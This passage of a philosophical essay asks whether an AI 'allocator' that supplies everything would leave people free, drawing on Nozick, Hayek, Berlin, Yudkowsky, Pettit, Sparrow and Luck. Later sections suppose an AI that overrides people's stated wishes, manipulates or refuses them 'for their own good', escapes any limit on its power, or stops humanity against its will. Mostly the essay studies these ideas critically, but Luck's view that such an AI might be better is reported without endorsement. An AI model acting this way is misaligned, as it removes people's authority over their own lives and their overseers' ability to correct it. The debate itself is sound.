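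In the cash version, the allocator does not need to stop or reverse anything people do with the money. The cleaner can spend her grant on basketball or give it to her sister. The allocator interferes only by collecting taxes. Free services also require taxes, along with some limits on transfers. For example, the cleaner probably would not be allowed to rent out her free flat and sleep at her sister's.

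Nozick's argument applies most strongly to direct allocation. Imagine that each person gets 100 credits a week to spend on whatever the machines produce, and a violinist in the cleaner's building starts charging one credit for a concert. If 300 people come each week, she has four times as much to spend as anyone else. The allocator can ban the charge, confiscate the credits or let her keep them. But if it lets everyone keep what they earn this way, other people's choices will increasingly determine who gets what.

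The allocator could make credits expire every Sunday so that nobody built up a fortune. Nozick anticipated a rule like this and asked why, if people may keep what others give them only for a limited time, they should be able to keep it at all. The violinist could reply that a week of good dinners is better than nothing, but she still could not save for a better violin, however much her audience wanted her to have one.

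The allocator would also have to control production. Nozick wrote that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults", which Freiman quotes with approval. Freiman reports that Cohen would tolerate private enterprise only as long as it remained rare. That tolerance would help the violinist, but her freedom would then depend on how few other people wanted to do the same.

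### Hayek and the only spring in the desert

Friedrich Hayek worried less about transfers than about how much power the allocator would have. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he defines coercion as controlling a person's circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, she has to serve someone else's ends instead of following her own plan. Charging a high price is not usually coercion. A famous painter who asks an enormous fee for a portrait does not coerce his customers, because they can easily live without one.

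Hayek treats the owner of the only spring in an oasis differently. He imagines that people settled there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but then the other spring dried up, and now they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek calls this true coercion, although the owner has not threatened violence. He says a manager in a mining town can have similar power, as can any employer during severe unemployment, but he expected such cases to be rare in a prosperous and competitive society. The evidence on monopsony suggests he was too optimistic about competition, though an employer who underpays his staff has far less power than someone who controls all the water.

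An allocator that supplied everything would be like the monopolist in Hayek's example who owns the only spring in an oasis. On Hayek's definition, it would not coerce the cleaner by giving her water, food and a flat unconditionally, because she could still pursue her own ends. It would coerce her if it threatened to cut her off unless she moved to another city. Hayek's remedy for a dangerous monopolist is to make him treat all his customers alike, as the rule of law requires of governments. For an allocator, this would mean fixed rules and no special terms for people it wanted to influence. The rules could still give the cleaner's neighbour, who uses a wheelchair, extra money for taxis, provided every other wheelchair user got the same.

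Even with such rules, Hayek would want more than one provider. He thought a person is protected from coercion when no single agent controls all the means she needs, whether or not she owns property herself. So in his view, even if the cleaner owns almost nothing, she is safer with many possible employers than with only one. He quotes Leon Trotsky, the exiled Soviet leader, who wrote that where the state is the only employer, opposing it means slow starvation. An unconditional income would remove that threat for as long as the allocator kept paying it.

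Hayek's other argument, which does not depend on threats, is that whoever has sole control of the means must also decide which ends they will serve (*The Road to Serfdom*, 1944). Suppose the allocator has enough spare electricity to heat a swimming pool or run a telescope, but not both. It must decide whether the swimmers' aims or the astronomers' matter more. In a market, the electricity would go to whichever group was willing to pay more for it.

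Hayek's argument only partly supports markets as they are, because people with more money have more influence over what firms produce, so the cleaner's wishes count for very little. If everyone had a decent income, each person could rank her own ends and have some effect on what others made for her. The argument therefore supports the cash version over direct allocation, and arguably over a market in which some people have nothing to spend.

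Hayek supported a guaranteed minimum. *The Constitution of Liberty* distinguishes a state that prevents destitution from one that decides what position everybody deserves, and he objected only to the second. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he endorsed a uniform minimum income for people who could not earn enough to live on, which the state would pay directly without interfering with wages or prices. This income was conditional, so a cleaner who could earn a living would not qualify if she quit. But if machines left almost nobody able to earn a living, the same principle would cover nearly everyone.

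### Whether running a business is a basic liberty

John Tomasi's objection would apply even if nobody ever upset the allocator's pattern. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), he starts from John Rawls's view that a liberty is basic if citizens need it to develop certain moral powers, including the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Rawls counted choosing an occupation and owning personal belongings among the basic liberties, but not owning a business or making whatever contracts one likes. Tomasi argues that these are basic too, because people shape their own lives partly through their economic decisions. One of his examples is Amy, a college dropout who works as a dog groomer and eventually opens her own grooming shop, which is something she has made of her life as well as a source of income.

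Freiman makes a similar point about food. One person organises community meals because she likes introducing her neighbours to new dishes, and another opens a restaurant for the same reason. Freiman does not see why a liberal society should respect the first project and prohibit the second.

Critics answer that most people exercise few of these liberties. Few American workers are self-employed, as Cetty's figures showed. The cleaner has never run a firm and spends her nights carrying out her supervisor's plans. An economy in which most people work under someone else's direction provides little of the authorship that Tomasi values so highly.

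The small number of business owners does not refute Tomasi. He could reply that few people stand for election, yet the right to do so is basic. That right also benefits people who never use it, because they can vote for someone who does. Similarly, the cleaner has more employers to choose from if other people may start firms. Freiman adds that taking a job is an economic choice too, and quotes the economist Don Lavoie, who points out that many workers prefer a steady wage to the risks of managing a business.

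Amy's case suggests that permission is not enough. If it matters that Amy can open her shop, it also matters that the cleaner could afford to open one, and a guaranteed income would let her try without risking her home. Tomasi accepts a tax-funded safety net, so his argument is compatible with some forms of the cash version. Under direct allocation, Amy could groom her neighbours' dogs as a favour but could not charge for it, hire an assistant or open a second shop. This would be a loss even if she had everything she needed, though mainly for people who want to build a business like hers.

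### Taxing machines instead of people

Full automation would weaken Nozick's case against taxes. If a robot cleans the offices while its owner sleeps, a tax on the robot's profits takes none of the owner's working hours, so his comparison of taxation to forced labour no longer fits.

Nozick assumes that maintaining a pattern of holdings requires someone either to prevent transfers or to take things back. Automation would also allow a third response, which he does not consider. An allocator that already had its own machines could leave every transfer alone and make up any shortfall from new production. If the cleaner spent her food money on concerts, the allocator could feed her anyway. This would work for a guaranteed minimum but hardly for equality, since giving a million fans another $250,000 each, to make them as rich as Chamberlain, would cost $250 billion.

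Libertarians would ask how the allocator got its machines. Nozick says that people create a society's product partly by saving to pay for equipment and organising production, and he objects to the seizure of profits as well as to taxes on wages. Suppose the cleaner had saved for ten years to buy two cleaning robots. A tax on the robots' earnings would take part of what she had worked for, even though she no longer worked. Cohen (1986) describes but rejects the principle behind this objection, which is that people own themselves and, by using their abilities properly, can come to own unequal shares of natural resources that the state may then neither take nor limit.

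This argument defends the woman with two robots well, but it is a weaker defence of a company that owns most of a country's machines. Machines need metal, land and energy, which come from natural resources that nobody made. Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves, but *G. A. Cohen’s Vision of Socialism* notes that they also want equal access to external resources. They could support taxing the value of the land and minerals that the machines use and distributing the proceeds to everyone.

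Another common argument is that owners owe society a share because they rely on public roads, courts and research. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, considers this argument about Chamberlain's use of public infrastructure and finds that it faces economic and philosophical puzzles. One obvious puzzle is how much he owes, since he may already have paid for the roads through his taxes, and other people used them without becoming rich.

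Nozick does limit ownership, adapting John Locke's condition that taking something into private ownership must not leave other people worse off than they would otherwise have been. He believes that a free market will not breach this limit. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) supposes that he must be comparing the market with a state of nature in which nobody has property, which would be a very low standard. If a few owners held all the land and machines and had no use for the cleaner's labour, she could be worse off than a forager, so even Nozick would have to grant her something. But he might grant her only as much as a forager could gather, which would not include a train ticket to Glasgow.

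Cohen also questioned how much self-ownership is worth without access to anything else. He concluded that egalitarians could not get the equality they wanted by accepting self-ownership and insisting on equal resources, though he called this an "initially attractive strategy". In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, he imagines a world with two people, Able, who can produce things, and Infirm, who cannot. They jointly own everything except themselves, so Able may not use anything without Infirm's consent. A libertarian would complain that this makes Able's ownership of himself useless. Cohen replies that a worker without property is in much the same position, because he needs a capitalist's permission to use anything. Under full automation, the cleaner could not even offer her labour in exchange for that permission.

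A historical theory could also support claims against the owners if they or their predecessors had taken things unjustly. Nozick admits that he knows of no thorough account of how to rectify such wrongs. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the rights holders of about 500,000 books to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. Such rectification can return a lot of money, but it would not help the cleaner unless she could show that someone had wronged her.

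Nozick's theory would allow an allocator if owners willingly gave or sold it their machines, because each transfer would be as voluntary as buying a basketball ticket. As long as people ended up no worse off than in the state of nature, he would see no injustice, however much the cleaner came to depend on the allocator. Hayek would still object, because a single system would control everything she needed.

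## Berlin's warning about coercion in the name of the true self

Nozick and Hayek feared that an allocator would take people's property or control everything they needed. Isaiah Berlin was more worried about rulers who force people to do something and then tell them they are freer for it. An allocator that gave the cleaner whatever she asked for would not do this. But a benevolent system that knew her well would notice that she sometimes asks for things that are bad for her, and might act instead on what she would want if she were better informed.

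At the start of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin says that if everyone agreed on the ends of life, the only questions left would be about means, which experts or machines could settle. He did not expect people to agree. Much of the lecture is about thinkers who felt sure they knew what everyone really wanted.

### How self-mastery turns into coercion

Berlin traces how an attractive idea of freedom came to justify tyranny. His account has four steps:

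(1) A person is free when she is her own master.

(2) Her passions can enslave her, just as other people can, so she has a higher, rational self that should rule and a lower self that should obey.

(3) Someone wiser may know better than she does what her higher self wants.

(4) The higher self is her real self, so anyone who forces her to do what it wants is carrying out her own will, and she is free.

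Suppose the cleaner has started a nursing course but watches television every evening instead of studying. She may admit that she is letting herself down, which is roughly what (2) describes. Her sister may see more clearly than she does that she would love nursing, as (3) allows. If her sister takes the television away, she coerces the cleaner, perhaps for the cleaner's own good, but according to (4) this is not coercion at all.

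Berlin rejects (4). He accepts that people can be blind to their own interests, that it is sometimes right to coerce them for the sake of something like public health, and even that this can enlarge their liberty. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if she were different with what she actually chooses. In a 1962 television interview, he accepted that other goods, such as security, can justify controlling people whether or not they want those goods, but said that curtailing freedom "isn't the same as freedom".

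A ruler who admits that he is coercing people has to show that the benefit is worth it, but one who believes he is freeing them thinks he has nothing to justify. He can also dismiss any protest as coming from their lower selves.

Berlin thinks this reasoning also relied on a doubtful assumption, that the aims of all rational people fit into a single pattern, which some people can see better than others. If they did, every conflict would be a sign that somebody was being irrational. But the swimmers and astronomers who both want the allocator's spare electricity could know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want different things. An allocator that expected better information to end their dispute could easily conclude that one group had not yet understood its own wishes.

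### A historical tendency

The idea of being one's own master does not logically require (4), and Berlin does not claim that it does. He says the positive idea of liberty developed by steps that were not always logically respectable. A tyrant could misuse negative liberty in the same way, by claiming that the "real" person inside each subject must be left alone and then suppressing the actual person for interfering with the real one. Berlin claims that positive liberty has been easier to misuse this way, because talk of self-mastery already suggests a person divided in two.

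This is a historical claim, and the lecture supports it mainly by tracing ideas through philosophers such as Rousseau, Kant, Fichte and Hegel. It is hard to know how much those ideas contributed to the coercion, because dictators may have coerced people for other reasons and borrowed whatever justification was popular. So we cannot reject a case for the allocator just because it appeals to positive liberty, but we should check whether it depends on (4).

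In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin conceded that belief in negative liberty had also helped to produce great and lasting social evils, because people had used it to defend unrestrained laissez-faire, which left the weak at the mercy of the strong. He even said that one could argue for the welfare state or socialism as validly from negative liberty as from positive liberty. But he still thought that defenders of laissez-faire had used sleight of hand much less often than defenders of positive liberty had.

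That may be too kind to them. Epic Systems also treated its staff as having made a choice that many would not have recognised as their own when it told them that coming to work would count as accepting its new terms.

### Taylor on being wrong about one's own desires

In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor replies that we cannot avoid (2). Some of Berlin's allies hoped to keep tyrants out by defining freedom as only the absence of external obstacles. Taylor compares this strategy to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany, which the German army went around in 1940.

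He argues that even external obstacles reduce freedom in proportion to how much they interfere with people's important purposes. Communist Albania banned religion but presumably had far fewer traffic lights than Britain, and nobody would call Albanians freer for that reason. To compare freedom in the two countries, we have to rank people's purposes by importance.

Taylor then points out that people also rank their own desires and can regard some of them as obstacles. He gives the example of a man whose irrational fear keeps him out of the career he wants. Suppose the cleaner has a guaranteed income and a college place, but panics at the thought of exams and never enrols. Nobody is stopping her, but she would gladly be rid of the panic, and it seems reasonable to say that it makes her less free. She could also misread her own motives, and sincerely say that she no longer wants to be a nurse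 when she is really afraid. Taylor concludes that people are not the final authority on whether they are free.

This commits Taylor to (2) and part of (3), but not to (4). He says that wise people who know us well can advise us, but that no official body could have a doctrine or technique for correcting us, because people differ too much in what fulfils them. *Taylor y Berlin sobre la cuestión de la libertad* (2007) similarly interprets Taylor as fitting positive freedom into liberalism without the oppressive collectivism that Berlin feared.

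An AI allocator weakens Taylor's safeguard. A ministry has to apply the same doctrine to millions of people, but an AI that had talked to the cleaner every day for 20 years could have a theory about her alone. It might understand her fear of exams better than her sister does. If that is possible, we cannot rely on officials' ignorance to protect her. But even a very wise friend is only entitled to advise her. Berlin's objection to (4) still holds even if (3) is true, because knowing what would fulfil someone doesn't mean she has agreed to it.

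### Christman on where desires come from

John Christman tries to keep positive liberty without letting anyone judge which desires are worthy. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991), he argues that what matters is how a person came to have a desire, not what the desire is for. Roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist acquiring it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. Her reflection must also be reasonably consistent and free of self-deception and outside manipulation.

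Suppose the cleaner gives up nursing to look after her mother. An official who judged desires by their content would ask whether this was a good enough life for her. On Christman's view, we should ask how she came to want it. If she thought it over, the choice is hers even if the official disapproves, but it may not be if a relative hid the letter offering her a college place. An allocator could therefore support positive liberty by providing education and accurate information and by stopping people from deceiving her, without favouring any particular life.

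Some philosophers think this standard is too low. Marina Oshana argues that a person who willingly accepts a life under someone else's control is not autonomous, however carefully she chose it. If the cleaner reflected for a year and then permanently handed all her decisions to the allocator, Christman could still count her desire to do so as her own, but it is hard to say she would still be governing herself.

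A more worrying problem is that part of Christman's test is hypothetical. Judging whether she would have resisted a desire means guessing how she would have reacted to something she never noticed. Parents, advertisers and accidents shape everyone's desires, so an allocator could nearly always find some flaw in the history of a desire it disliked. It would then be speaking for an imaginary version of her again. It would be safer for the allocator to tell her what it has found and let her decide whether she still wants the thing, much as we would widen people's options before asking them again about preferences they had adapted to hardship.

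### Yudkowsky on extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explains what it would mean for an AI to act on people's better-informed wishes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

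A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, burn A, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make his own mistake. Several of these would get Fred the diamond, but they treat him very differently. Opening the boxes lets him make an informed choice, while secretly moving the diamond gives him what he asked for without his ever finding out that someone arranged it.

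Yudkowsky notices that in simple cases we skip the extrapolation and just say that Fred wants box B. This is (4) on a small scale. It does no harm here because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. Berlin mentions a similar case from John Stuart Mill, who would let us hold a man back from a collapsing bridge if there was no time to warn him. The man surely does not want to fall into the river.

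The danger grows as the imagined person gets further from the real one, a gap Yudkowsky calls distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wish if someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need a long education first. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Berlin quotes the German philosopher Fichte, who defended compulsory education by promising the pupil that "you will later recognize the reasons" for it. This promise appeals to medium distance, and a ruler can use it to justify almost anything.

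Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligent AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. He meant this as a way to decide what the AI should do next, which might include replacing itself, not as a scheme for running people's lives.

He includes several safeguards. The AI should require much more agreement to steer people towards something than to prevent something. If people's wishes were too uncertain or contradictory to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He would prefer the system to set a few background rules that anyone could learn, rather than "optimize every detail of individual lives". Before the final launch, the programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge"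 to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

These safeguards would prevent some of what Berlin feared, because the AI would not assume that everyone's aims must fit together. Yudkowsky also cares about how paternalism hurts people. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He thinks that between human beings, if one person has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

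Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a powerful AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred insisted, Yudkowsky would not call that helping Fred. This is reasonable if the wish is fatal, but it leaves open how harmful a wish must be before the genie may refuse.

When a questioner asks what happens if someone disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky replies that it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. This comes close to (4), since it treats Fred's objection as a quarrel with himself. But Yudkowsky also says that the result has no moral authority and that nobody has to change their mind because of it. This second reply avoids (4), because the system could overrule Fred without claiming that he had agreed.

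Another questioner worries that a majority's extrapolated wishes could lead the AI to coerce a minority. Yudkowsky admits that they could, but he will not write a bill of rights into the starting design. He thinks that would impose his own morality on humanity, and that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Berlin could hardly have accepted leaving them out, because he believed that some minimum area of personal freedom must be safe from every authority. A list with three mistakes also seems better than no list, provided people can correct it later.

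Yudkowsky called part of the essay obsolete even as he published it, and in 2016 he wrote that the idea was too complicated for the first advanced AI anyone tried to build. Philosophers had already found a deeper problem with similar theories. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one person could know what all her possible lives would be like to live, because some experiences make it impossible to appreciate others. For example, someone who remembers great luxury cannot see a simple life the way a person who has known nothing else does.

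If Sobel is right, there may be no single answer to what the cleaner would want with full knowledge. She might want to be a nurse if the allocator showed her a simulated birth first, but not if it started with a death, so whoever chose the order would be making part of her decision.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by contrast, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. An allocator that worked like a good housing officer would follow rules about flats and appeals without needing a theory of who the cleaner might become.

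### When someone asks for something harmful

Suppose the cleaner gave up smoking six years ago and has often said she is glad she did. After a terrible week she asks the allocator for cigarettes. It predicts, with good reason, that she will be smoking 20 a day by spring and will bitterly regret it. It could respond in four ways.

The allocator could try to persuade her. It could remind her how hard it was to stop, which would give her a reason and leave the decision to her. But if it waited until she was tired and then played a recording of her late father coughing, it would be using what it knows about her to get around her judgement. Berlin thought that deceiving or manipulating people for their own benefit treats them as material for someone else's plans. He pointed out that if freedom meant simply doing what one wants, a "hidden persuader" could free people by conditioning them to want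 whatever he had prepared for them. A useful test is whether the persuasion would still work if she knew how the allocator had chosen it.

The allocator could set a default, for example by leaving cigarettes out of a smoker's weekly delivery unless she ticks a box and waits a day. She can still get them with little effort, and the delay gives her a chance to change her mind. Defaults become more troubling when one system sets thousands of them, since few people would check them all.

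The allocator could raise the price. If she has 100 credits a week and a packet costs two credits to make, it could charge her ten. She can still smoke, but each packet leaves her with eight fewer credits for other things than if she paid only what it cost to make. The charge would be paternalistic if its aim were to make her stop, but not if the extra eight credits only covered the cost of treating smokers. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) found that people who were likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes were higher. This suggests that some smokers welcome the help, but it does not show that the tax makes them freer.

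Finally, the allocator could refuse. With cash or free services, she could still buy cigarettes in a shop, but under direct allocation a refusal amounts to a ban. Refusing would also overrule some people by mistake. If nine out of ten people who asked for cigarettes would regret it, refusing 1,000 people would overrule 100 who would not.

A refusal is much easier to defend if the cleaner asked for it in advance. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent signed up, but people who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to have stopped smoking, and this held in a surprise test after a year. If the cleaner had told the allocator to ignore any request for cigarettes until the summer, it would be holding her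 to her own choice, and nobody would have to guess what her higher self wanted.

If she never asked, Berlin would let the allocator argue that refusing does more good than harm, as long as it admits that she loses some freedom. That admission could be difficult for a system whose goal is to satisfy people's informed wishes, because by that measure a refusal is a success and her anger does not count. To avoid this, its designers would have to make it record each refusal as an overruled request, tell her why, and count the override as a loss.

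### AI paternalism in practice

AI companies already face a minor version of this problem. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its AI system Claude should behave, says that if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy, which means respecting her actual decision. But its test for when people may rely on Claude is whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is hypothetical, like Yudkowsky's test. The stakes are lower than with an allocator, because a user who finds a chatbot patronising can switch to another.

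People may not object when an AI takes over their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects. An AI model did most of the classifying, so the figures are rough. Even so, they suggest that the cleaner could rate an allocator highly while it gradually took over her judgement.

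### Which arguments for provision survive

Cohen's argument about money does not depend on the idea of a true self. The woman on the platform wants to go to Glasgow, says so, and would go if nobody stopped her. Van Parijs wants people to have the means to do whatever they might want to do, so he does not have to decide which wishes are authentic. The claim that a guaranteed income frees workers from their employers does not depend on a true self either, because the cleaner already knows that she wants to leave.

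Sen's argument mostly survives Berlin's warning too, since he compares the opportunities people have, including those they never take up. But he often describes these as opportunities people have "reason to value", and an allocator could abuse that phrase if it alone decided what counted as a good reason. He avoids this danger as long as citizens debate their priorities in public and each person may decline what she is offered.

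Berlin's warning defeats the claim that the cleaner is freer in the flat, job and diet that suit her true nature, even though she keeps asking for different ones. The arrangement might make her healthier, and someone could defend it for that reason, but not as a gain in freedom. The warning also applies to Marx's "to each according to his needs" if the allocator limits her visits to her sister and tells her that she does not really need more.

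Some paternalistic policies fall in between. Paying a basic income in instalments instead of a lump sum, as Van Parijs proposes, takes an option away from the cleaner at 20 but gives her more options at 60. We can defend this by comparing what she could actually do at each age, without claiming that her older self is the real one. At 20, she might still reasonably complain if she wanted the lump sum to open a shop.

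The cash version avoids most of these problems because an allocator can pay the cleaner without any view about what she should want. They are harder to avoid with direct allocation, because the allocator has to decide how many cigarettes, pianos and nursing places to provide before anyone asks. It could plan from what people have requested in the past, or from what it thinks they ought to request. In the second case, the cleaner might never hear a refusal, because the things the allocator disapproved of would not exist.

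## Whether a benevolent provider is still a master

Many critics of employers would call the cleaner unfree even if her supervisor treated her well, because she depends on him to keep treating her well. If they are right, a kind allocator would leave her unfree for the same reason. Elizabeth Anderson objected to private government in general, not just to cruel bosses, and an allocator that refused to answer questions would be a private government over far more of the cleaner's life.

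A defender of the allocator could avoid this conclusion by saying that power makes people unfree only when someone uses it. But then most of the workers Anderson worried about would no longer count as unfree, because their employers have so far left them alone. The first premise of the case for the allocator would cover only poverty and employers who actually interfere.

### Pettit's definition of domination

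In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit breaks domination down into three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that

(1) it is able to interfere with the other,

(2) it can do so arbitrarily, and

(3) the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

Interference includes taking an option away, attaching a penalty to it, threatening to do either, and lying about what the options are. An agent can interfere on an arbitrary basis if it may interfere or not as it pleases, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the person affected. Its interference may still be reasonable, so an agent with excellent judgement can meet condition (2). A tax inspector who has to follow laws that citizens control does not meet it, so she interferes with people without dominating them.

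Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. He says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with her employer's permission. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) say much the same about kindly slave owners and nineteenth-century husbands. The slave of a kind master may be better off than the slave of a cruel one, but both can do only what their masters allow.

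According to Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest it. If the allocator moved the cleaner to a flat across the city, she would need some way to object that the move ignored her interests and a real chance of reversing it, not just an explanation.

Nobody can have complete protection against everyone else, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" to judge how much is enough. People pass if they can look each other in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons for fear rather than fear itself, a brave slave fails it even if he feels none, and a timid citizen can pass it even if she fears people who cannot interfere with her. Pettit applies the test to the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving home, and he allows that social norms can provide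 some of the protection. For example, a rich man may leave his neighbours alone because he does not want them to shun him. Shunning might not deter an allocator, so laws and engineering would have to provide more of the protection.

### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

One objection is that a machine has no will, so nobody can be at its mercy. Hamilton reports a version of this from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no intentions, leaves officials less discretion, and does not get hungry or take offence. The cleaner might well prefer a fixed formula to a welfare official who can stop her payments because he dislikes her.

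This argument is a good one if the allocator is a simple formula. But Pettit uses a standard definition on which a system is an agent if it reliably achieves its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A program that pays everyone the same sum each month barely meets this definition, while an allocator that plans a country's production and decides who lives where would easily meet it. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that an algorithm may simply transmit the will of its creators, in which case the creators would be the cleaner's masters.

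Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), explains differently what is wrong with having a master. He thinks people mainly object to being another person's inferior. In his view, only individual human beings can be superiors in this sense, and ranking a person below a collective body such as a state is a kind of category mistake. Ranking her below a machine would presumably be one too, so an allocator that no individual controlled would not make anyone an inferior.

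This addresses only one of the cleaner's complaints about her supervisor, that he looks down on her. She also resents him for changing her shifts whenever he likes, and an allocator could do that too. Pettit replies to Kolodny that people with masters complain first about being vulnerable to their masters' power and only then about rank, which seems right in her case.

### Sparrow's three answers

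In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever took control and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Researchers have since tried to work out how to make very capable AI friendly to people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that people would not be free even under a friendly AI, because it would still have power over them, as a kind owner has over pets. He considers three ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating us.

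A benevolent AI might interfere with people only when that was good for them. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. People would be safe only as long as the AI remained benevolent, and they could not resist it if it changed.

The AI might instead ask people what they want and do what they decide. Sparrow thinks this is closer to freedom but still falls short. Power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that a government must listen to its citizens and that they can stop it if they remain unconvinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, it would consult people only because it chose to, and it could stop at any time.

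Finally, the AI's designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow says this is not enough if it could still harm people should it want to. People would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence and is unsure whether a machine with one would still count as an agent. Fixing its motives would also be risky, since its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

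There is little difference between an AI that never wants to harm us and one that cannot want to, because a machine's wants come from its design in either case. Lovett and Pettit suggest a clearer distinction when they say that protection has to hold even if the powerful agent's preferences change, and that self-restraint is not enough, however virtuous. A limit on what the allocator can do might pass this test, but a limit that consists entirely of what it wants would fail. For example, if the allocator had no machine that could lock the cleaner out of her flat, her home would be safe from it whatever it came to want.

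Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. His argument depends on the AI being too clever to control. An allocator that its operators could correct or switch off would not be a master in his sense, but then we would have to ask who controlled the operators.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument roughly as follows.

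(1) We should want to be free.

(2) If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.

(3) A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.

(4) So we should not want one to exist.

He then replaces the superintelligence with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God would also be benevolent and might also listen to what people want, but nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow's doubt about built-in limits does not separate the two cases, because God cannot want to do evil but still counts as an agent, and most decent people could not make themselves want to torture a child for fun. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject at least one of the premises.

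Luck questions (1). He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their way of life. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is clearly better, even though that AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, which means as free as possible while something could still interfere for the right reasons. He compares this to parenthood. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to interfere arbitrarily with their children, because removing it would deprive the children of the intimacy and care they need.

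The example does show that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination. But it supports a power to stop people from attacking others, and an allocator could have that power without deciding where the cleaner lives. The comparison with parents is weaker still, because children grow up, and until then courts and relatives can step in. Luck does not argue that adults resemble children, and he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

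Luck accepts that people would be less free but argues that the loss might not be bad. A defender of the allocator could use his argument to show that the cleaner should accept its rule, but not that its rule would make her freer.

### Whether domination is inescapable

Calling the allocator a master would be a weak objection if everyone always had masters. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's theory implies they do. On that theory, a government avoids dominating its people only if they are strong enough together to resist it. But then they are also strong enough together to crush any individual. Smaller groups raise the same problem. When the cleaner walks into a café, the other customers could throw her out if they all decided to, and only their self-restraint prevents it. Republicans do not count self-restraint as protection, so by their standard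 the customers dominate her.

Kolodny agrees. He thinks nobody would be safe if every other person and group turned against them, so on the republican view nobody is free.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might form a group do not yet have a group's powers. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and two people who live nearby would each like to attack her but could not do it alone. To attack her together, each must know that the other is willing, and they need an obvious plan, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society they will probably never find out that they are both willing, because asking is risky. They therefore cannot attack her now, though they might become able to. By contrast, each white customer in a café in the segregated American South knew that the others would back him up if he told a Black visitor to leave, so the customers dominated the visitor even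 if nobody said a word.

Pettit puts the distinction more generally. You are dominated if an existing agent can interfere with you, but not if such an agent merely might come to exist, though that possibility may also worry you if it is likely.

This answers Simpson's general charge but has one awkward result. Lovett and Pettit discuss a slave with three benevolent masters, any two of whom could control him if they worked together. Until they work out how to do so, nobody dominates him, even if they could work it out in a minute. Lovett and Pettit concede that he would still have good reason to flatter them.

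The allocator is a much easier case. It already exists, knows what it can do, and needs no accomplices, so Simpson's objection does not help its defenders. If anything, the reply to Simpson makes their position harder to defend. Lovett and Pettit say citizens can control a government only if they know that many others would support a protest against abuses. This condition may fail, they say, where rulers intimidate people or where bread and circuses have made them indifferent to politics. An allocator that carried everyone's messages could hide how many people were unhappy. It might not need to if it kept people so well fed and entertained that they lost interest in politics.

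### Designs that would lessen its power

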